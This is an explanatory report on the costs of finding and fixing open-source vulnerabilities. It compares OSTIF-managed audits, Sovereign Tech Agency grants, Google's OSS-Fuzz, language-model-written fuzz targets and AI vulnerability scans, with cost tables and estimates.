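Many sponsors that still prefer audits go through OSTIF, which Derek Zimmer founded in 2015 in response to Heartbleed. OSTIF agrees the scope, chooses an audit firm, manages the contract and publishes the result. In a typical case described in OSTIF's *2024 Independent Security Audit Impact Report*, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) ordered the first audit of Notary, a tool for signing software so that users can check where it came from, in early 2023. OSTIF chose the firm Ada Logics for its experience with fuzzing.

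An audit starts with choosing which code to review, because a large project may have millions of lines and few sponsors can afford a thorough review of them all. For instance, auditors of the cryptocurrency software Bitcoin Core examined the part that exchanges messages with other computers and the components it affects, according to OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). A narrow scope leaves most of the code unexamined, but OSTIF warns that covering too much on a limited budget produces weak results everywhere.

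The auditors then usually write or update a threat model, which helps prevent the sort of report van Gulik complained about. A careless line in a build script is serious if strangers can supply the script's input, but may not matter if only the developers run it.

OSTIF considers both manual review and automated tools necessary to search the code, since tools are fast but people understand the context better. The auditors also have to keep asking the maintainers questions, because public documentation may be wrong or out of date. Frequent contact prevents misunderstandings from accumulating in the final report.

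Many audits also produce fuzzers that the maintainers can keep running. OSTIF (2026) lists 26 new ones for Jackson, a family of Java libraries for reading and writing data. For GNU libmicrohttpd2, a small web server library, the auditors built nine fuzzers and connected them to OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for continuous fuzzing. These fuzzers covered 35% of the library's code. For the compiler project LLVM, the auditors' whole job was to repair and extend the fuzzing setup, which raised coverage from 1.1 million to 2.4 million lines of code.

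The maintainers normally fix the flaws before OSTIF publishes the audit, and the auditors check the fixes. Ada Logics reviewed Notary in March and April 2023 and reported seven findings, all of which the maintainers had fixed by July. Sometimes the auditors write some of the fixes themselves. In the Jackson audit, they submitted patches for 14 of the 19 issues they found, as van Gulik had wanted.

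CNCF ordered a second audit of Notary in April 2024, covering only new features, and OSTIF gave it to a different firm, Quarkslab. The audit produced 11 findings: one medium, one low and nine informational, according to OSTIF's *CNCF Managed Audit Program Report 2025* (2026). OSTIF describes all 11, including the informational ones, as findings "with security impact". It also says that projects tend to have less severe flaws in a second audit than in the first. That may be true, but the Notary results can't confirm it because the two audits examined different code.

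Maintainers have more reason to cooperate with these audits than with the Commission's bounties. A CNCF project needs an audit to reach "Graduated", the foundation's highest maturity level. Jordan Harband, who maintains nvm, a tool for switching between Node.js versions, found the auditors willing to listen. In *2024*, OSTIF's review of that year, Harband recalled that some of their warnings turned out to be nothing and others were more important than they had first seemed. Discussing which were which took time. OSTIF says it has paid thousands of dollars to maintainers who take part in security work, but it doesn't publish how many hours they spend.

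### What OSTIF's audits cost

The seven audits that OSTIF arranged for Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency in 2024 are among the few with published hours. OSTIF reports that specialists worked 1,865 hours, or about 266 per project, for $472,000. This comes to $253 an hour, including OSTIF's administration.

The price of about $9,400 per fixed issue, from the previous section, covers issues of every severity. OSTIF's later report has enough detail to estimate how many of the 50 were serious. The curl audit produced two informational findings, and of Jackson's 19 issues, four were moderate and none more severe. OSTIF gives no ratings for the 11 security issues fixed in LLVM, eight of which involved memory corruption. But all six critical and high findings in its report came from other projects, so OSTIF evidently didn't count any of LLVM's as serious. If the 50 issues include all 32 of these, the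 other 18 are spread over nvm, Node.js, and the web frameworks Express and Fastify. Even if all 18 were serious, the price would be about $26,000 per serious fix, and the true figure is probably much higher.

An earlier programme has better data. Between September 2022 and November 2023, Amazon contributed $500,000 and the Eclipse Foundation $240,000 to ten audits, averaging $74,000 each. OSTIF's *Independent Security Audit Impact Report* gives a price of $6,592 per bug fix or tool, which, allowing for rounding, is the total divided by the combined number of fixed vulnerabilities (88) and tools (24). Excluding the tools, the cost is about $8,400 per vulnerability. Counting only the 19 critical or high-severity vulnerabilities, it is about $38,900 per fix. If the sponsors would otherwise have paid $5,000 for each tool (an assumed price), subtracting the tools' value would reduce this to about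 $32,600.

OSTIF tells sponsors that finding a vulnerability in one of its audits costs "a few thousand dollars". That figure holds only if you count vulnerabilities of every severity, and usually only if you count the tools as well. OSTIF's review of the year, *2023* (2023), divides $1.75 million by 35 critical or high-severity vulnerabilities and reports a cost of about $5,000 each, but the correct figure is $50,000.

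The 2024 review doesn't allow the same calculation because it groups medium findings with critical and high ones. Its spending of $1.85 million, at $3,700 per fixed vulnerability or tool, implies a total of about 500 fixed vulnerabilities and tools. The table below gives the cost per serious fix wherever OSTIF has published both the amount spent and the number of critical and high findings. The rows overlap, so they can't be added up.

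| Audits covered | Money | Serious fixes | Cost per serious fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 audits, 2015–2023 | just under $3 million | 100 | about $30,000 |
| Amazon and Eclipse, 2022–2023 | $740,000 | 19 | $38,900 |
| All work in 2023 | $1.75 million | 35 | $50,000 |
| CNCF, 2021–2025 | over $3 million | 131 | over $22,900 |
| CNCF, 2025 | over $500,000 | 13 | over $38,500 |
| Sovereign Tech Agency, 2024–2025 | $642,000 | 6 | $107,000 |
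| All work in 2025 | $2.8 million | 16 | $175,000 |

Timing partly explains the 2025 figure. OSTIF published 24 audits that year but worked on 49 projects, and 25 engagements were under way in January 2026. Some of the $2.8 million must have paid for audits whose findings were not yet public. If half of it did, the cost would fall to $87,500 per serious fix, still well above the 2023 figure. The cost per serious fix also depends on which projects are audited. All six serious findings for the Sovereign Tech Agency came from four projects: three from conda-forge, which distributes scientific software, and one each from libmicrohttpd2, the logging library Logback and the web framework Ruby on Rails. The audits of curl, Jackson and LLVM added to the cost without adding any serious fixes, although a clean result from a good auditor is still useful.

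Some of OSTIF's counts are also hard to reconcile. It reports 131 critical and high flaws from the CNCF audits alone since 2021, but elsewhere reports only 121 from all its work over ten years. For 2025, it reports 13 serious findings in CNCF projects, but its summaries of the eight audits contain only seven. The other six may come from audits it has not yet published. Counting only the seven would raise the 2025 CNCF cost per serious finding from at least $38,500 to at least $71,000. The table's range of $23,000 to $175,000 is therefore a better guide to the rough cost than any single row.

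Maintainers fix a larger share of the flaws found by audits than of those found by AI scanning. OSTIF reports that maintainers fixed every critical, high and medium finding from 2025, whereas only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers had been patched by early November 2026. An audit produces few serious findings at a time, and someone stays in touch with the maintainers until they have dealt with those findings. The record for lesser flaws is less clear. OSTIF says on its website that more than 98% of the 231 findings from 2025 have been fixed, but its annual report gives 80% for the 181 low and informational ones, which would make the overall share about 84%.

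These prices exclude the maintainers' unpaid hours. They include OSTIF's overhead, which took 13% of its money in 2025, and often the patches and tools that the auditors wrote. Most of the rest is probably the cost of skilled labour, judging by the hours spent per finding. In 2024, specialists spent more than 3,000 hours on CNCF projects and reported 28 findings of medium severity or above, which is over 100 hours each.

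### Paying for upkeep as well as audits

The Sovereign Tech Agency, which belongs to Germany's federal agency for disruptive innovation, spends most of its money on work other than audits. It began in October 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund, which pays developers to maintain and improve widely used open-source components. The fund had €11.5 million for 2023 and €17 million for 2024, according to the agency's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Over those two years, it paid OSTIF about $777,000 for audits, less than 3% of the total.

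Demand for this money far exceeds the supply. By the time the fund became an agency, it had received 500 applications worth €114 million and had made €23.5 million available, according to heise online's *More than funding*. For 2025, the German parliament's budget committee approved almost €29 million for the agency's programmes, including about €18.4 million for the fund, according to heise online's *Budget 2025*. But parliament didn't pass that budget before the national election. In *Applications Open*, the Sovereign Tech Agency warned applicants that the government was working under a provisional budget and that decisions could take several months longer. Developers who depend on such a grant for their salary may not be able to wait that long.

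In the United States, OpenSSF's Alpha-Omega project, which Microsoft and Google first funded in 2022, similarly combines audits with longer-term support. It paid for an audit of OpenSSL and, in 2024, for lightweight audits of 25 AI projects, both through OSTIF. It also gives organisations such as the Python Software Foundation grants to employ their own security staff. The European Commission offered similar support on a smaller scale in EU-FOSSA 2, paying Drupal's developers to fix known security bugs and automate part of their patching. The programme's hackathons let maintainers work together in person, and the founder of the web framework Symfony said that the team did more than two months' work in under two days.

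Such spending is hard to put into the cost formula, because a maintainer who simplifies risky code may prevent a flaw that nobody will ever count. The benefit is easier to calculate where serious flaws are already waiting for repairs. In the invented example, raising the share of serious flaws that maintainers fix from 50% to 75% produced three more fixes for an extra $6,000 of their time, or $2,000 each. That is a small fraction of what any of OSTIF's programmes paid for a serious fix, because someone else had already paid to find and check the flaws.

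Europe may soon have more money for this kind of work. The Sovereign Tech Agency is piloting an EU-wide version of its fund. Its *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey*, open until 30 November 2026, asked developers which shared components most needed support, though naming a project did not guarantee it funding.

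## OSS-Fuzz and the cost of continuous automated testing

Code keeps changing after an audit contract ends. In December 2016, Google launched OSS-Fuzz, which it had developed with the Core Infrastructure Initiative. The free service fuzzes important open-source projects every day. Google argued in *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016) that memory errors in such projects can have widespread consequences and that even experienced developers struggle to find them in routine audits.

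One early user was FreeType, a library that displays text on over a billion devices. A few hours after a change to its code, OSS-Fuzz found that the library could read past the end of a block of memory. The service notified the maintainer, the maintainer fixed the mistake, and the service confirmed the fix, all within a day.

### How the service works

A project first has to supply a fuzz target, a small piece of code that passes the fuzzer's input to the part worth testing. In an image library, that part might be the function that opens a picture. By default, OSS-Fuzz downloads the project's latest code once a day, builds it together with the target and starts fuzzing.

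Random bytes rarely test much of a program's code, because most programs reject malformed files immediately. OSS-Fuzz therefore makes small changes to existing inputs and records which parts of the code the program runs on each one. If a changed input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it further. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes this as coverage-guided mutation, where coverage is the share of the code that the inputs have reached.

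OSS-Fuzz also builds each program with sanitizers, the kind of memory checker that a fuzzer would have needed to notice Heartbleed.

When an input makes the program fail, a system called ClusterFuzz sends the developers a private report. To find out when the flaw arrived, it reruns the input on a version halfway between one that works and one that fails, and keeps halving the gap until it has narrowed down the change responsible. It also keeps retesting the input on new versions to see whether the developers have fixed the flaw. The report becomes public after a confirmed fix or after 90 days, according to *Raise or Check?*

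One flaw can cause thousands of crashes, so ClusterFuzz groups them by stack trace, the list of functions that were running when the program failed. This doesn't always work. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, examined reports from a fuzzer that Google runs on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that executes JavaScript. Between April and September 2026, ClusterFuzz filed 178 of this fuzzer's findings as vulnerabilities. Only 37 had led to a fix and were neither duplicates nor intended behaviour. In one case, ClusterFuzz opened a report and closed it the same day without a developer touching it. The report was probably a duplicate of another whose fix had removed the flaw, but ClusterFuzz hadn't grouped the two because their stack traces differed slightly.

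### What it has found

Five months after its launch, OSS-Fuzz covered 47 projects and had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz*. The latest official totals, from Google's own *OSS-Fuzz* page, show that by May 2025 the service had helped developers find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. By August 2025, it covered 1,320 projects.

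Developers fix most of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz reports. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) covers 72,660 reports from the service's bug tracker, of which 56,173 (77%) were marked "fixed". The rest included open reports and crashes that nobody could reproduce. An earlier study of 44,102 reports, *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023), found that bugs had been in the code for a median of 324 days when they were detected, and that developers took a median of two days to fix them after that.

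The share of OSS-Fuzz reports that were fixed is far higher than the one in eight for Anthropic's scans. The comparison isn't quite fair, since many OSS-Fuzz reports are years old. Duplicates that close automatically may also inflate that share and shorten the median time. But OSS-Fuzz does have advantages, since every report includes an input that triggers the failure and somebody has usually done the work of adding the project to the service.

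The rate at which OSS-Fuzz finds bugs falls quickly after a project joins. Shirai and colleagues studied 878 projects with at least a year of data, counting each build as one fuzzing session. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects and the second in 20%. The rate fell below 5% by the 26th session and then stayed around a median of 2.2%. At one session a day, that means finding a bug on about eight days a year. An older study that Shirai and colleagues cite found that recent code changes had introduced 77% of the bugs. OSS-Fuzz therefore searches a project's old code quickly, then mainly catches new mistakes.

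### Estimating the cost

The publicly known costs are mostly rewards for people who connect projects to the service. Google began offering $1,000 to $20,000 per project in 2017. By early 2023, it had paid more than 65 contributors over $600,000, an average of about $9,000 each, and raised the maximum to $30,000, according to SecurityWeek. Google's *OSS-Fuzz Reward Program Rules* offer up to $5,000 for an initial integration and up to $15,000 for an ideal one. Contributors can also earn up to $1,000 for each 10% increase in a project's coverage, or up to $11,337 for a new sanitizer that finds at least two real vulnerabilities. Audit sponsors sometimes pay for fuzz targets too, as they did for Jackson.

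Google doesn't publish what it spends on computing or staff, so any total has to be an estimate. The best starting point is Böhme and Falk's 2020 report that Google was fuzzing its own software and open-source projects on more than 25,000 machines. Running 25,000 machines all year takes 219 million machine-hours. By then, the fuzzers had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in open-source projects.

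The low estimate below assigns 40% of the machines to open source, to match its share of the bugs, and the high estimate assigns all of them. The hourly prices of one and five cents, the team sizes and the $300,000 per employee are assumptions. Google's count of 13,000 vulnerabilities by May 2025 averages about 1,540 a year. The last row is an estimate of how many were serious, based on the audits funded by Amazon and the Eclipse Foundation, where 19 of 88 vulnerabilities (22%) were critical or high severity.

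| Annual cost to Google | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $0.9 million (10,000 machines at 1 cent an hour) | $11.0 million (25,000 machines at 5 cents an hour) |
| Staff | $1.5 million (5 people) | $6.0 million (20 people) |
| Rewards | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| Total | $2.5 million | $17.1 million |
| Per vulnerability fixed | $1,600 | $11,000 |
| Per serious vulnerability fixed | $7,400 | $51,000 |

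At the rates in the invented example (20 hours for a serious flaw, ten for a lesser one and $100 an hour), fixing one serious vulnerability and the three or four lesser ones that come with it adds about $5,600 for the maintainers' work. That brings the range to roughly $13,000 to $57,000 per serious fix. This excludes the hours that maintainers spend on their fuzz targets and on tens of thousands of ordinary bugs.

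This range overlaps with the $23,000 to $175,000 that OSTIF's audits cost per serious fix, before counting maintainers' time. Continuous fuzzing is therefore probably no more expensive than auditing and may be several times cheaper, though the estimate is rough. Its weakest part is the number of machines. OSS-Fuzz covered about 160 projects when Böhme and Falk wrote and now covers eight times as many, so Google may use far more computing now. Each extra $1 million a year would add about $3,000 to the cost per serious fix. The share of flaws that are serious is also uncertain, because OSS-Fuzz mostly finds memory errors, while auditors look for all kinds of flaws.

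Even Google may not know exactly what it costs to find a bug this way. Groß wrote in October 2026 that the company had put some effort into making ClusterFuzz more efficient but had not tuned it for the lowest cost per bug.

### Why new flaws cost exponentially more

An average cost is of little use for predicting what more machines would achieve. Böhme and Falk explain that each additional flaw requires multiplying the number of machines because some flaws are much harder to trigger than others.

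Suppose that a random input has probability *p* of triggering a particular flaw. After *n* inputs, the probability of having found it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

While the probability of finding a given flaw is small, doubling the number of inputs roughly doubles it. Once it gets close to one, further inputs add little because the fuzzer has probably already found the flaw. The expected number of flaws found is the sum of these probabilities over all the flaws in the program.

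In a hypothetical example, a machine tests 100 million inputs a day on a program with a long series of flaws. One input in 10 million triggers the easiest flaw, one in 100 million triggers the next, and each later flaw has a tenth as many triggering inputs as the one before it.

| Machines running for one day | Expected flaws found | Machine-days added for the latest flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | – |
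| 10 | 2.7 | 9 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 900 |

Ten machines would find the first 1.7 flaws in 2.4 hours instead of a day, at the same cost, because ten machines running for 2.4 hours use one machine-day. But each additional flaw the sponsor wants found by the end of the day multiplies the cost by ten.

Böhme and Falk note that this result fails if all flaws are equally easy to trigger or if only one is left. In those cases, doubling the number of machines roughly doubles the chance of a discovery until most of the flaws have been found. Their evidence that real programs contain a few easily triggered flaws and many rarely triggered ones comes mainly from code coverage and crashes. They could count distinct vulnerabilities only in a set of 25 programs that each contained a known one.

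They also simulated thousands of machines by dividing the times in recorded fuzzing runs, so a six-hour run represented 360 machines running for one minute. This assumes that every machine instantly shares its useful inputs with all the others. In a small test without sharing, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers did little better than 32 that ignored coverage. Real costs would therefore rise even faster than in their results.

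The steep curve helps defenders who search first. Suppose Google's 25,000 machines stop finding flaws, so Google runs 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical flaws and has them fixed. By Böhme and Falk's reasoning, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find up to five more in a month. That protection disappears if the attacker has a better fuzzer or a different method, which may easily find flaws that Google's fuzzer rarely finds.

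Improving the search is therefore usually a better investment than adding machines. *Raise or Check?* tested one way of doing this on 15 projects. A statistical model used code changes and coverage to estimate each day's risk of a new vulnerability, and OSS-Fuzz would then run extra sessions on the riskiest days. In simulations, the most efficient strategy needed about 92 extra sessions per vulnerability, compared with 172 for a simple rule that made no predictions. Another option is to fuzz neglected code. Fuzzing found a bug in the first session for more than a third of projects, so connecting a new project may find more bugs than adding machines to an old one.

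### What fuzzing misses

A fuzzer can't find a flaw in code it never runs. In December 2024, a researcher at GitHub found 29 vulnerabilities, several of them high-risk, in GStreamer, which plays audio and video on many Linux computers, even though OSS-Fuzz had been testing it for seven years. The project had only two active fuzzers, which covered about 19% of its code, whereas OpenSSL had 139. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* attributes this partly to false confidence, since developers may assume a project in OSS-Fuzz no longer needs their attention.

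The untested code may also belong to another project. Poppler, a library for reading PDF files, had 16 fuzzers and about 60% coverage. Evince, a document viewer on the Ubuntu operating system, used both Poppler and DjVuLibre, a library for an old format of scanned documents. OSS-Fuzz didn't test DjVuLibre at all. The GitHub researcher found a critical flaw in it, and a colleague then showed that an attacker could take over a computer if the user opened a malicious file.

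High code coverage does not guarantee that a fuzzer will find a bug either. In one example from GitHub, a fuzzer ran a function 1,910 times without a failure, although the function crashed whenever one field had the value 4,312. The fuzzer had already covered every line, so coverage could not guide it to that value. Some flaws also need inputs that are too large or too slow for fuzzing. One in the libxml2 library needed a file of more than two gigabytes, while a common fuzzer limits inputs to one megabyte. Another, in Poppler, took 12 hours to trigger, while fuzzers usually stop each test in well under a second.

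Logic errors are harder still for fuzzing to find. A program can show one customer's files to another without crashing or touching the wrong memory, and a sanitizer won't detect this unless someone has written a check for that specific mistake. Fuzzing finds some logic errors, but a sponsor worried about passwords and permissions would probably learn more from an audit.

Fuzz targets can also stop building when a project changes its code or build tools, and OSS-Fuzz then can't test the new version until someone repairs the target. *Keeping Fuzzers on Duty* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of the projects in OSS-Fuzz have this problem. If that share applies to all 1,320 projects, the service isn't testing the current code of about 260 of them. Google's staff often don't know the project well enough to repair the target, and the maintainers often don't know enough about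 fuzzing.

Even a working fuzz target can cover a smaller share of a project over time. Shirai and colleagues found that the encryption library Mbed TLS kept growing while its fuzzers ran a nearly constant number of lines, so the share of code tested steadily fell. Both problems come from a shortage of people's time, which more computing wouldn't fix.

### Fuzz targets written by language models

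Since 2023, Google has used language models to write some of this missing code. A model writes a fuzz target from information about the project and a function to test. If the target doesn't compile, the system can send the error messages back to the model for another attempt. By November 2024, these targets had covered more than 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 projects and found 26 vulnerabilities, according to SC Media. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reported that one vulnerability had probably been in the code for two decades, and that another was in a function of the cJSON library that a human-written target already tested.

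These finds were useful but few. Over about a year and a half, they amounted to roughly 1% of the vulnerabilities OSS-Fuzz typically finds in that time. The models covered about 14,000 new lines of code for each vulnerability they found. The new targets will keep running, so they should find more as the projects change.

Later systems have produced better targets. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) tested an improved method on 243 functions in projects from OSS-Fuzz. In one-hour runs, over 78% of its targets increased coverage of the intended function, and the method found 15 new vulnerabilities in 11 projects. However, models sometimes invented a function instead of calling the project's real one. The resulting targets passed the automatic checks without testing anything useful, so the researchers had to add a check for invented functions.

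A bad target can also create work for maintainers. Suppose a function requires a list with at least one item, and the rest of the program always provides one. A target that passes an empty list will cause a crash that no attacker could cause in the real program. *SAFuzz* (2026) reports that such mistakes often cause false alarms in targets generated by Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen. OSS-Fuzz's low rate of false reports therefore depends on accurate targets. If a model writes thousands of them and nobody checks the assumptions, maintainers will have to sort through the crashes.

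Repairing broken targets may be a better use of AI, because it is easier to check whether a repair worked. Zhao and colleagues built a system of AI agents that reads the error log, looks for the change that broke the build, tries a patch and returns to an earlier version if the patch makes things worse. It repaired 62 of 128 broken builds using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model. A successful repair took a median of 23 minutes and changed five lines of code. Computing cost an average of $0.33 per successful repair.

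That price leaves out the 66 failures, but even if each failure cost three times as much as a success, the total would be less than $1.40 per repaired build. Few other ways of spending a dollar on security would restore daily testing to a whole project, though checking the patches almost certainly costs more than generating them. The 48% success rate may also be too optimistic, because Zhao and colleagues chose the system's settings on the same 128 builds and included only failures they could reproduce. Maintainers' acceptance of 29 of the system's patches in 28 projects is more convincing than that rate. Three of those patches were for builds that had been broken for more than a year, and two were for builds that had never worked.

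In July 2026, Google extended its use of AI from fuzz targets to fixes by connecting OSS-Fuzz to CodeMender, an agent that writes patches for memory flaws in C and C++ projects. Kilian and Ingram, who both work at Google, explain in *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) that the system tests whether each patch removes the crash without breaking other functions, and sends nothing to projects that restrict AI-written code. They also argue that fuzzing remains necessary because continuously scanning large codebases with the best AI models is too expensive for most projects. For now, Google's engineers review every patch before a maintainer sees it. This moves some of the work of fixing from maintainers to Google, but Google hasn't published how many hours the reviews take or how many patches maintainers accept.

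## How an AI scan works and what it costs to run

Published prices for AI scanning range from $6 for a whole project to more than $9,000 for a single run, depending on how much code the model reads, how many times it repeats the search and what its maker charges. This range makes it hard to check Kilian and Ingram's objection that AI scanning costs too much for most projects.

### The steps of a scan

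A scan usually begins by mapping the program. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) describe using AI to search the Linux kernel, Apple's operating system, web applications and other software for flaws. They first work out where outside input enters the program, which parts handle that input and what other open-source code the program contains. They then choose which parts and types of flaw to focus on. Ordinary software can do some of this mapping at almost no cost.

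In Anthropic's scans, the model first rated how likely each file was to contain bugs, from 1 for a file that only defines constants to 5 for one that handles data from the internet or checks who is logging in. Carlini and colleagues then started a separate run of the model on each file, beginning with the highest ratings. Giving each run its own file keeps hundreds of runs from finding the same bug, and because the highest-rated files come first, a sponsor who runs out of money halfway will have searched the likeliest places.

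Each run happens in an isolated copy of the program with no internet connection. The model receives a one-paragraph instruction, which is essentially to find a vulnerability. It reads the code, identifies a possible vulnerability and runs the program to test it, adding debugging code if needed. It may repeat this many times. At the end of the run, the model either states that there is no bug or submits a bug report with a working demonstration.

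Reported memory errors are easy to test because a memory checker can confirm them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had not yet seen a false positive in the video library FFmpeg. For other flaws, a successful demonstration proves less. Bajaj and colleagues' agents (models with software that lets them run commands) reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications. The agents had run a demonstration of each one on a local copy, but many of the reports were false. One described a way to expose the passwords of several critical applications, but only a developer who already had access could have used it.

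Besides computing time, testing can require equipment and human labor. When Bajaj and colleagues searched the built-in software of small devices, the agent requested a Bluetooth sniffer, which records wireless traffic, and recommended brands and models to buy. A person then had to operate the devices.

Finally, another run of the model checks whether each reported flaw is real and important. This removes reports of flaws that are technically valid but would affect almost nobody. In the web applications, a similar filter discarded about half of the reports, and the researchers checked the rest by hand.

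### How the bill adds up

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The computing cost of a scan is therefore

computing cost = runs × tokens per run × price per token

A larger codebase usually needs more runs because it has more files worth searching. It may also need more tokens per run, since the model has to read more of the surrounding code to understand each file.

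The price per token varies within a single run. A model keeps no memory between steps, so the software resends the whole conversation at every step. The AI company stores a temporary copy, called a cache, and charges a low price for rereading it. *30 days with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), by the security company Tenable, gives an itemised bill for one Tenable engineer, who made 71 runs on 37 of the company's code repositories in June 2026.

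| Type of token | Price per million | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text added to the cache | $12.50 | 1.99 billion | $24,839 |
| Text reread from the cache | $1.00 | 7.77 billion | $7,774 |
| Text written by the model | $50.00 | 0.15 billion | $7,266 |
| Other input | $10.00 | 0.18 billion | $1,839 |
| Total | | 10.1 billion | $41,718 |

Most of the scanning cost was for text the model read. The text it wrote made up 1.5% of the tokens and 17% of the cost.

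Because the model rereads the conversation at every turn, long runs cost disproportionately more than short ones. Suppose that each turn adds 20,000 tokens of code, test results and reasoning, of which the model writes 1,500. At the prices above, the cost grows like this:

| Turns in the run | Adding to the cache | Rereading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.50 | $0.90 | $0.75 | $4.15 |
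| 20 | $5.00 | $3.80 | $1.50 | $10.30 |
| 40 | $10.00 | $15.60 | $3.00 | $28.60 |

Four runs of ten turns would cost $16.60, or 42% less than one run of 40 turns. This is another reason to give each run a narrow task, although the saving shrinks if all four have to read the same background code first. Tenable also found that an ordinary coding agent, told to search a complex service, used most of its context working out how the service was built and had little left for the search.

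The median cost of Tenable's runs was about $47, but the mean was $588 because a few deep searches of large services used most of the tokens. The most expensive run cost just over $9,000. A sponsor who tried scanning a few small projects could therefore badly underestimate the cost of scanning a large one.

A model also finds different issues each time it searches the same code. In Tenable's experience, each pass finds half as many new issues as the one before. If the first pass finds half of what the model can find, the second brings the total to three-quarters and the third to seven-eighths. Tenable stops there. Suppose a pass costs $588 and the model can find 16 flaws. The first pass finds eight at $74 each, the second four at $147 each, and the third two at $294 each. A fourth would find one flaw for $588. More passes wouldn't reveal flaws that the model can't recognise, and Tenable doesn't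 know whether it has found most of the real flaws in its code.

Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanning software, warns in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* that continuous use of the model could cost $500,000 per full-time employee per year. The company reached this estimate by taking one analyst's bill for a month of intensive testing, roughly $41,700, and multiplying it by 12. Its 11 testers used about 40 billion tokens in a month, or 3.6 billion each, so this analyst used nearly three times the average. With the same mix of tokens, the average tester's usage would have cost about $15,000 a month. Few open-source projects could pay even that, and it excludes the wages of the engineers who checked the findings.

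### What the AI Cyber Challenge cost

The first large public test of such systems was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. In the finals, the systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of these and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The software's maintainers found and fixed one of those 18 at around the same time.

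DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task and compared this favourably with bug bounties, which can pay hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a task is much smaller than a vulnerability. Programme manager Carney's slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge* show that a system could succeed at a task by demonstrating a flaw, patching it, assessing a report about it or grouping these results. The same flaw could therefore count as several tasks for each of the seven teams.

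According to the slides, total spending was $359,000, which implies about 2,400 successful tasks at $152 each. The systems found only 72 different flaws, including the planted ones, so the cost was about $5,000 per flaw. That figure covers only computing, and it includes seven teams searching the same code. Language models accounted for $82,000, or 23% of the total, and other computing made up the rest.

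The teams used models that are now well out of date, so these prices are a poor guide to the cost of a scan today. The finalists went on to search real projects for prizes. By March 2026, they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 commercial and open-source projects, and DARPA had awarded $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That is $10,000 per flaw, close to the $9,400 per fixed issue in the audits that OSTIF arranged for the Sovereign Tech Agency in 2024. But a prize may be more or less than the work cost the team.

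### Anthropic's searches of OpenBSD and FFmpeg

Anthropic searched OpenBSD in a thousand runs that cost less than $20 each on average, or less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the worst flaw cost less than $50. That flaw was a 27-year-old mistake that would let an attacker crash an OpenBSD machine over a network.

One success is weak evidence of what it would cost to find such a flaw again. Suppose each run has a one in a thousand chance of finding it. A thousand runs would then miss it 37% of the time, and a sponsor who wanted to be 95% sure of finding it would need about 3,000 runs, at a cost of up to $60,000. The real runs each concentrated on a different file, so the true chance could be much higher or lower. Anthropic could estimate it only by repeating the whole search several times.

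The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. If "several hundred" means 300 to 700, each run cost between $14 and $33, much like those on OpenBSD. The model found several flaws, including a 16-year-old one in the code for H.264, a common video format, which fuzzers had tested heavily for years. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the old flaw critical, because they think an attacker would struggle to do more with it than cause a crash. FFmpeg's maintainers had fixed three of the other flaws by the time Anthropic published its results, or one for about every $3,300 spent on computing.

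These searches were expensive and used one of the most capable models available. A smaller budget can achieve more if ordinary software first filters out code that an attacker can't reach.

### Filtering the code before the model reads it

In *OpenAnt*, Korda and Evron (2026) tested the free scanning tool of that name on eight open-source projects with 64,132 functions in total. A conventional program traced which functions could receive outside input and kept 2,281. A language model then judged that outsiders could exploit 586 of these if they contained a flaw. A stronger model flagged 376 as possibly vulnerable, and 190 remained after it tried to work out how a remote attacker would use each one. Finally, a model wrote and ran a test for each of these, and 144 tests succeeded.

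The whole evaluation cost $1,461, of which 73% was spent deciding which functions were exposed. Korda and Evron estimate that doing this for every function would have cost about $23,700. They describe the saving as more than 96%, but that is the share of functions the filter removed, and their cost figures give a saving of about 94%.

| Project | Functions | Functions sent to a model | Cost | Reproduced candidates | Cost per reproduced candidate |
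|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 15,232 | 390 | $443 | 1 | $443 |
| n8n | 16,009 | 794 | $393 | 49 | $8 |
| WordPress | 12,177 | 393 | $244 | 13 | $19 |
| Flowise | 3,564 | 303 | $229 | 64 | $4 |
| paperless-ngx | 1,065 | 179 | $92 | 9 | $10 |
| object-browser | 1,268 | 110 | $31 | 4 | $8 |
| Rails | 13,818 | 89 | $23 | 1 | $23 |
| eShopOnWeb | 999 | 23 | $6 | 3 | $2 |

Codebase size did not reliably predict the cost of a scan. Rails has almost as many functions as OpenSSL, but scanning it cost about a twentieth as much because far fewer of its functions passed the filter.

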